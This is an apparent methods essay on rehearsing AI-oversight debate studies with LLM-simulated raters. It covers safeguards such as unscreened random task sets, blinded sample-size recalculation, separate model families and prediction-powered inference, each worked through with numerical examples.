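With five interviews, a team has a 67 per cent chance of seeing a mistake that 20 per cent of people make, and a 23 per cent chance of seeing one that 5 per cent make. Ten interviews raise these chances to 89 and 40 per cent. The chances may be lower for mistakes caused by skimming, since people probably read more carefully with an interviewer present. Adding simulated raters won't help if none of them ever makes the mistake.

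Simulated interviews don't yet seem to reproduce what real participants say. *Evaluating applications of generative artificial intelligence in questionnaire design, evaluation and testing* (2025), a conference programme from the European Survey Research Association, summarises early results from Timo Lenzner and Patricia Hadler. They gave GPT-4o ten questions that their institute had already tested on people. The problems it identified as an expert reviewer often overlapped with those that experts found, but the answers it gave to follow-up questions as a simulated participant only marginally matched those of real respondents.

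Counting faults is also a poor way to compare methods. Roberts and colleagues review earlier research in which their checklist found more problems than interviews or informal expert review. But the checklist's users may have been too quick to report problems, and other studies found that interviews and expert review better predicted which questions would cause trouble in the field. Similarly, UnexpectedParrots may have found many more faults than the model without simulation but improved the final data only slightly more, or no more.

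### Has anyone compared the finished studies?

No study appears to have directly compared simulated and human pilots yet. Hazra and colleagues rated criticisms and asked researchers for their opinions, but did not test whether the revised survey produced better data.

In the closest test, Bafna and colleagues registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 survey questions before anyone had answered that year's survey. They simulated 1,271 people who had taken the previous year's survey by giving the model each person's answers to 258 questions. They compared the predictions with the answers of 1,161 people.

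The model ranked the questions fairly well by average answer (rank correlation 0.71), which could help a team spot questions that nearly everyone will answer at the same end of the scale. The model was much worse at ranking the questions by how much people's answers varied (0.31). Two random halves of the human sample agreed almost perfectly on both rankings, so noise in the human data doesn't explain the model's errors.

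Bafna and colleagues didn't test whether the model could find misunderstandings, and didn't compare it with a human pilot. They point out that a good ranking doesn't show that using it would help researchers choose better questions, and suggest testing that against small human pilots.

A team could compare methods of finding faults in wording on a single draft study. It could revise one copy after a simulated pilot, another after think-aloud interviews and a third after a model had only read the draft, then randomly assign new participants to the three versions. Follow-up questions would show how many people had misunderstood each version. Results from one draft might not apply to others, so researchers would need to repeat the test on many studies to learn which method generally works best.

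## Which safeguards keep a simulated pilot from distorting an oversight study?

Suppose a team has drafted 200 questions for a debate study, each with two possible answers, and wants to rehearse the study on simulated raters without letting the simulator's errors shape the final result. Nobody appears to have tested a full set of safeguards for this, so the team has to borrow methods that statisticians and clinical researchers use for similar problems.

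### Which decisions may rest on simulated answers?

Before running the simulator, the team writes down which decisions simulated answers may settle. The team may reword a question that confused simulated raters, but only after a person rereads it and agrees that it is faulty. It may also run a few hundred simulated raters through the study to find software faults, such as unsaved answers or raters shown the wrong condition.

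The team can also rehearse its analysis by running the complete script on the simulated answers, then on many artificial data sets in which debate makes no difference. Only about one in 20 of those data sets should give a significant result. The artificial data can also include the "deviant but plausible" cases that Jessica Hullman recommends in *Validating language models as study participants*, such as raters who report 50 per cent confidence in everything or quit halfway through. If the script breaks, the team should fix it whether or not any real rater would behave that way.

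This safeguard bars the team from using simulated answers to decide the final number of raters, the final set of tasks, or whether an effect is worth testing. These decisions depend on how people respond, and a simulator can be wrong about that in either direction. Under this rule, the team will sometimes pay to test an idea that the simulator correctly predicted would fail. A team that can't afford to test all its ideas can still rank them by simulation if it reserves one place for an idea drawn at random from the rejects. After enough studies, the results for these randomly drawn ideas will show how often the simulator rejects ideas that work.

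### Leaving some tasks unscreened

The team still wants to use the simulator to avoid tasks that are too easy. So before any simulated rater sees a task, the team randomly divides the 200 tasks into three groups.

| Group | Tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 40 | Compare people with simulated raters |
| Unscreened | 60 | All go into the main study |
| Screened | 100 | The simulator helps choose 20 for the main study |

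Simulated raters judge the 100 tasks in the last group with a consultant's help. The team discards the 50 tasks the raters find easiest and draws 20 at random from the rest. In the main study, each person works in only one condition and judges 12 unscreened tasks and four screened ones, in mixed order.

The 60 unscreened tasks are a random sample of the 200, so they give a fair estimate of debate's benefit across the whole pool, however bad the simulator is. The team names this estimate in advance as its main result. The screened tasks show what the team would have reported if it had trusted the simulator, and the gap between the two results measures the effect of screening.

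The drawback is that some judgements go to questions that are too easy for debate to help. The team mustn't drop those questions after seeing the data. If it doesn't want easy questions, it can narrow the pool before the draw with a rule that doesn't use simulated answers, such as excluding any question that a quick web search can answer.

### What can 30 people reveal?

Next, 30 people each judge 12 of the 40 pilot tasks with a consultant's help, which gives nine human judgements per task. Simulated raters judge the same 40 tasks. No one in this pilot sees a debate, so the team won't have a noisy estimate of debate's benefit to plan around. The team tests the debate instructions separately, in think-aloud interviews.

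Because the team drew the 40 tasks at random, it can apply what it learns about the simulator to the whole pool. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar study, in which Manning and Horton defined the full set of scenarios they cared about and obtained human answers to a random sample. They used part of the sample to choose their prompts and the rest to score the model. The score is a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on the full set, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. The debate team fixes its prompts before the pilot, so it can use all 40 tasks for scoring.

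Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, offer a way to make the comparison. They work at UK AISI and designed their method for models that grade other models' outputs, but it suits simulated raters as well. For answers that are right or wrong, a simple version is

log-odds of a correct answer = overall level + rater type + task + (rater type × task)

Rater type is either "person" or "simulated", and its term measures how much more often simulated raters are right than people across all tasks. The task term measures how easy each task is for both kinds of rater. The interaction term measures how much people and simulated raters differ in which tasks they find hard. This term matters most for screening, because if it is large, a team that screens tasks with simulated raters will discard the wrong ones.

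An ordinary agreement score mixes these problems together. In one of Dubois and colleagues' examples, which uses artificial data, human and model graders seemed to disagree badly. Most of the disagreement came from the models giving consistently lower scores, and removing that constant gap made agreement much higher.

Suppose people get 64 per cent of the pilot tasks right and simulated raters get 82 per cent. The human average has a margin of error of about seven points, so the gap is real. Across the 40 tasks, simulated and human accuracy correlate at 0.41, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.11 to 0.64. The team had decided in advance that if the correlation was below 0.3, they would abandon the screen and fill those 20 places at random. The team therefore keeps the screen, although the interval includes correlations so low that the screen would be nearly useless.

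A pilot with 30 people is too small to show that the simulator is good enough. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing a range of differences too small to matter, and treating two kinds of grader as equivalent only if the whole interval for the difference falls inside that range. A common choice is 0.18 either side of zero on the log-odds scale, or about four percentage points at this level of accuracy. This pilot's margin of error is seven points, so its interval is too wide to fit. The team would need more than 90 people to show equivalence, even if the simulator's average were exactly right.

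### How many raters should the team plan for?

The human pilot also provides an estimate of how much scores vary between people. Each person's score is the percentage of their 12 tasks they got right, and the 30 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the scores are normally distributed, 29 times the sample variance, divided by the true variance, has a chi-squared distribution with 29 degrees of freedom. That quantity lies between 16.0 and 45.7 in 95 per cent of samples, so the 95 per cent interval for the true variance runs from about 0.63 (29/45.7) to 1.81 (29/16.0) times the estimate. The interval is approximate because scores out of 12 are only roughly normal.

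The team sets the effect size at ten percentage points rather than taking it from either pilot. Debates take longer to read, and a smaller gain wouldn't justify the time. *Estimation after blinded sample size reassessment* explains that planners of clinical trials usually set the effect at the smallest difference that would matter clinically, and often estimate the variance from earlier data.

For 80 per cent power, the variance of the estimated benefit must be at most (10/2.8)², or about 12.7. Suppose the benefit varies between tasks with a standard deviation of ten points. The choice of 60 tasks then contributes 10²/60, or 1.7, which leaves about 11.1 for the raters:

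raters per condition = 2 × (variance of rater scores) / 11.1

The table shows what this means across the pilot's interval.

| True variance, relative to the pilot's estimate | Standard deviation of scores | Raters needed per condition | Power with 73 raters per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 15.9 | 46 | 93% |
| 1 | 20 | 73 | 80% |
| 1.81 | 26.9 | 131 | 58% |

A team that planned from the middle row could end up with anything from a slightly wasteful study to one with not much better than even odds of detecting the effect. So this team budgets for 131 raters per condition but starts by recruiting 46, since it will need at least that many in any of these cases.

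Planning from the smallest effect worth detecting also has drawbacks. If debate helps by 15 points, about 30 raters per condition would have been enough. If it helps by six, the study will probably miss it, which the team accepted when it decided that six points weren't worth having. The variation between tasks is a guess, since nobody in the pilot saw a debate. If that variation is 20 points instead of ten, the number of raters in the middle row rises from 73 to 132, and adding tasks may be cheaper than adding people.

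### Checking the variance without seeing the result

Clinical researchers call the next step an internal pilot. As *Sample size recalculation based on the prevalence in a randomized test-treatment study* describes, they re-estimate uncertain quantities such as the variance from the first participants' data, adjust the sample size, and keep those participants in the final analysis.

After the first 92 raters, a colleague outside the analysis team removes the condition labels and passes on only the scores for unscreened tasks. The team calculates the variance of all 92 scores together. Mixing the conditions inflates it slightly, because with equal groups

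variance of the mixed scores = variance within a condition + (treatment effect)² / 4

Suppose the scores from both conditions, mixed together, have a standard deviation of 23 points. The formula then gives 96 raters per condition, so the team recruits 50 more for each. If it had stopped at 73, power would have been about 70 per cent. Mixing the conditions slightly inflates the variance, since a ten-point benefit adds 25 to a variance of around 500, so the team recruits a few people too many. The 95 per cent interval for the variance runs from about 0.76 to 1.37 times the estimate, which is much narrower than after the pilot.

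In trials with a yes-or-no outcome, researchers usually re-estimate the sample size from the overall success rate. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* explains that this preserves power without raising the false-positive rate. The overall rate wouldn't be enough in an oversight study, because each rater gives many answers and the rate doesn't show how much raters differ. The variance of scores calculated for each rater includes those differences.

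The team must not decide how many people to add based on the observed treatment effect. *Adaptive trial designs*, a review, reports that US regulators' draft guidance warned of more false positives and exaggerated effects when researchers do this. Anyone who knew the rule for changing the sample size could also work out the interim result from the new size. Blinded checks avoid most of these problems, and regulators generally prefer them. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the international guideline on adaptive trials, ICH E20, calls for stricter safeguards when the people adjusting the sample size can see the treatment groups.

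The check makes the budget less predictable. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* warns that the required sample may grow substantially if the original assumptions were far off. The team therefore needs a maximum sample size, here 131 per condition, and should register it and the formula before recruiting anyone.

### Keeping the models apart

If a single model writes the debates, checks the tasks for errors and plays the simulated raters, its blind spots would affect every stage. It might misunderstand a question, argue both sides badly, find nothing wrong with the task and then, as a rater, accept a bad argument. Some studies also suggest that models used as graders give higher marks to outputs from their own model family, according to the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*.

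The team uses one model family for the debaters and consultants, another for the simulated raters, and a third to flag tasks with two defensible answers. A person then checks the flagged tasks. The team can also test for favouritism using the method from *Skewed Score*, in which simulated raters from two families judge debates written by each of those families. If each family's raters are more easily persuaded by their own family's arguments, the simulated difficulty depends partly on whether the rater and debater come from the same family.

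Using separate model families means writing more prompts and managing more accounts, and the best model for one job may already be assigned to another. It also leaves many errors in place. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, point out that different models learn from overlapping data and so make correlated errors.

### Registering the simulator

The team registers the simulated pilot as well as the human study, to stop itself from adjusting the simulator until it shows the hoped-for benefit. Before running the pilot, it lists the model versions, prompts, personas, temperature and number of runs, along with the rule for keeping or abandoning the screen. Batistoni and colleagues similarly registered the models, training data, prompts and measures of success for their vaccination forecasts in advance, then listed every departure from the plan.

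The team should report every simulated run in the final paper, including abandoned ones, and explain which design decisions followed from them. It should also archive the simulated answers, because a company may withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the pilot. This takes some time and exposes false starts that researchers usually keep to themselves. Hullman and colleagues argue that if labs routinely published both how they had used models and the final human results, the field could find out how reliable simulated rankings are.

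### Using predictions in the final analysis

So far, no simulated answer has entered the final estimate. Prediction-powered inference would let the team include model predictions in it without assuming they are accurate.

Suppose 200 people each judge a different debate, and 70 per cent of them judge correctly. A model predicts the probability that each person will judge correctly, and its predictions average 80 per cent. For 5,000 other debates from the same pool that nobody has judged, its predictions average 78 per cent.

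The model is too optimistic about people. But it rates the 5,000 unjudged debates as slightly harder than the 200, which suggests that people happened to get a slightly easy set. The method adjusts the human average for this:

estimate = human average + λ × (average prediction for unjudged debates − average prediction for judged debates)

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model's predictions. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 70 + (78 − 80), or 68 per cent. With a weight of 0.5 it is 69 per cent, and with a weight of zero the team ignores the model. The model's predictions are too high, but this does no harm, because an error of ten points everywhere raises both average predictions equally and disappears when the team subtracts one from the other. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) states that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if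 the predictions are biased.

The adjustment helps only if the predictions track which judgements people get right. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the best weight and the variance that results from it:

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

variance of the estimate = (σ² / n) × [1 − ρ² × N / (n + N)]

Here *Y* is the human result, *f* is the prediction, σ² is the variance of the human results, and ρ is the correlation between the results and the predictions. People have judged *n* debates, and the model has made predictions for *N* more. When *N* is much larger than *n*, the last fraction is close to 1 and the variance is about σ²(1 − ρ²)/n. The human sample is then as informative as one that is

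1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as large. With a correlation of 0.36, about the best that GPT-4o managed in the Swedish vaccination trial, the gain is 15 per cent. In the example with 200 debates, the standard error would fall from 3.2 points to 3.0. A correlation of 0.5 would give a gain of 33 per cent, and the team would need about 0.71 to double its effective sample.

In an experiment, the predictions have to correlate with the outcomes within each condition. Chen and colleagues show that the variance of each group's average falls according to the correlation in that group. A model that can predict only that debate beats consultancy, and not which judgements within a condition will be right, doesn't reduce that variance. The team should also use the predicted probabilities rather than simulated yes-or-no answers. When Batistoni and colleagues replaced probabilities with such answers, the average gain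 from their pilot-tuned models in Sweden fell from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

The team can also do without a pool of unjudged debates. De Bartolomeis and colleagues have several models predict how each participant would respond in both conditions, including the one the participant never saw. Their method uses the participants' real answers to correct the predictions, and gives most weight to whichever models reduce the variance. It also includes an estimate that uses no language model, and relies on that estimate if the predictions are useless. In studies that they cut down to 75 people, the method matched the usual precision with up to 20 per cent fewer participants. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* develops related methods for experiments where researchers collect human answers from only some participants, and provides software for dividing a budget between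 people and predictions.

### What can go wrong with prediction-powered inference?

The method assumes that the judged debates are a random sample from the same population as the unjudged ones, or that researchers know how to reweight them to match. The model must also not have learned from either sample. The variance formula assumes independent observations, so if each person judges several debates, the analysis must account for correlation among that person's judgments.

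It also needs enough human answers to choose a good weight. Earlier work on the version with an adjustable weight promised that it would always improve on human data alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only for large samples. With normally distributed data and *n* human answers, the correlation must be above

1 / √(n − 2)

for the method to help. The threshold is 0.35 with ten human answers, 0.19 with 30 and 0.07 with 200. A model with a correlation of 0.36 would therefore be almost worthless to a team with ten answers.

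Choosing the weight and estimating the average from the same answers also tends to make the confidence intervals too narrow. Mani and colleagues recommend cross-fitting, in which the team splits the human answers in half, chooses the weight on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Cross-fitting raises the threshold slightly, to 0.28 with 30 answers.

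Prediction-powered inference can't correct for a bad choice of tasks. If debate helps by 14 points on the tasks selected with the simulator but by an average of ten across the pool, the method will give a more precise estimate of 14. Adding predictions for the discarded tasks wouldn't help if people had judged only the kept ones. If the model overestimates human accuracy by five points on the kept tasks and by 20 on the discarded ones, a correction learned from the kept tasks would leave predictions for the discarded ones 15 points too high. The 60 unscreened tasks avoid this problem because people judge a random sample of the whole pool, so the team can safely combine their answers with predictions for all 200 tasks.

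### When could a team use model answers uncorrected?

Ludwig and colleagues set two conditions for using a model's answers in place of human ones. The model must not have seen the study's materials in training, a condition they call "no training leakage". Its answers must also contain no measurement error, so that any analysis of them gives the same result as an analysis of human answers.

To limit leakage, Ludwig and colleagues recommend using models with published weights or documented training data and testing them on material that appeared after their training ended. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work reliably.

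The other condition is far harder to meet, because high accuracy isn't enough. Suppose a simulator gives the same verdict as people after every debate and after 90 per cent of consultancies, and is wrong whenever it disagrees with them. It agrees with people 95 per cent of the time overall, yet it makes debate look ten points more helpful than it is. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which 90 per cent accurate labels biased a regression estimate by about 30 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model is safe to use uncorrected for every purpose only if it reproduces the human measurement exactly.

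They also show that seemingly harmless choices of model and prompt can change a study's result. They had five models label financial news headlines as good or bad for a company, using nine prompts each, and related the labels to later share returns. The size and even the direction of the estimated relationship varied across combinations of model and prompt.

One safeguard is to collect human answers for a random part of the data and use them to correct the rest. In tests on samples of 5,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress, 250 human labels were enough to remove nearly all the bias, and 125 gave similar results. Correction also gives researchers less reason to search for a prompt that produces the result they want, because every corrected analysis estimates the result that human labels would give. However, these tests used short texts, on whose labels trained people mostly agree.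 Judgements in a debate study are noisier, so the team may need more of them.

These conditions also apply to pilots. A team that sets its sample size or chooses its tasks directly from simulated answers assumes that any errors in those answers don't matter, even if it later deletes all the answers.

### What the team reports

On the unscreened tasks, the 192 raters are right 62 per cent of the time after consultancy and 71 per cent after debate. The benefit of debate is nine points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2 to 16. On the screened tasks, the benefit is 14 points, with an interval from 5 to 23.

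The paper reports a nine-point benefit on the unscreened tasks as its main result, because the team named those tasks in advance and they represent the original 200 tasks. It separately reports a 14-point benefit on tasks chosen with a simulator's help.

The gap between the two results is five points, with an interval from −4 to 14, which is too wide to conclude with any confidence that screening exaggerated the benefit. One study of this size would reveal only a large distortion. If ten similar studies reported the same comparison, the margin of error on the average gap would fall from about nine points to three, and an exaggeration of five points would be clear.

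### Do the safeguards use up the savings?

In this example, the safeguards used to check the simulator increased the number of judgements by almost half. The main study involves 3,072 judgements, of which 768 are on screened tasks, and the human pilot adds another 360. Without the screened tasks and the pilot, the team would have needed only 2,304.

Nearly all of that money went on testing whether the simulator could choose tasks. A team that draws all its tasks at random doesn't need that test. It can still use simulated raters to find faults in the wording and software and to rehearse the analysis. It can skip the human pilot apart from a few think-aloud interviews, start with a modest first group of raters and use a blinded estimate of the variance to set the final number. The written rules, the lottery and the registration take perhaps a few days of work and no extra participants. This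 is the better plan for most small teams, because checking a simulator that ranks tasks poorly isn't worth the cost.

Screening makes more sense when tasks are expensive to run, such as debates that each need an hour of a surgeon's time. The team can spread the cost of checking the simulator over several studies that use the same kind of task. If it skips the check, it may lose far more money on a study that is too small or uses the wrong tasks than it saves on participants.

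Hullman and colleagues raise a similar objection to prediction-powered inference. By the time researchers have enough human answers to estimate a model's errors, they may have enough to answer the question without the model. In the debate study, a 15 per cent gain would be equivalent to adding about 29 raters. Recruiting that many is probably simpler than building and validating the predictions if raters are easy to find online, but the predictions may be worthwhile if the study needs scarce, expensive specialists.
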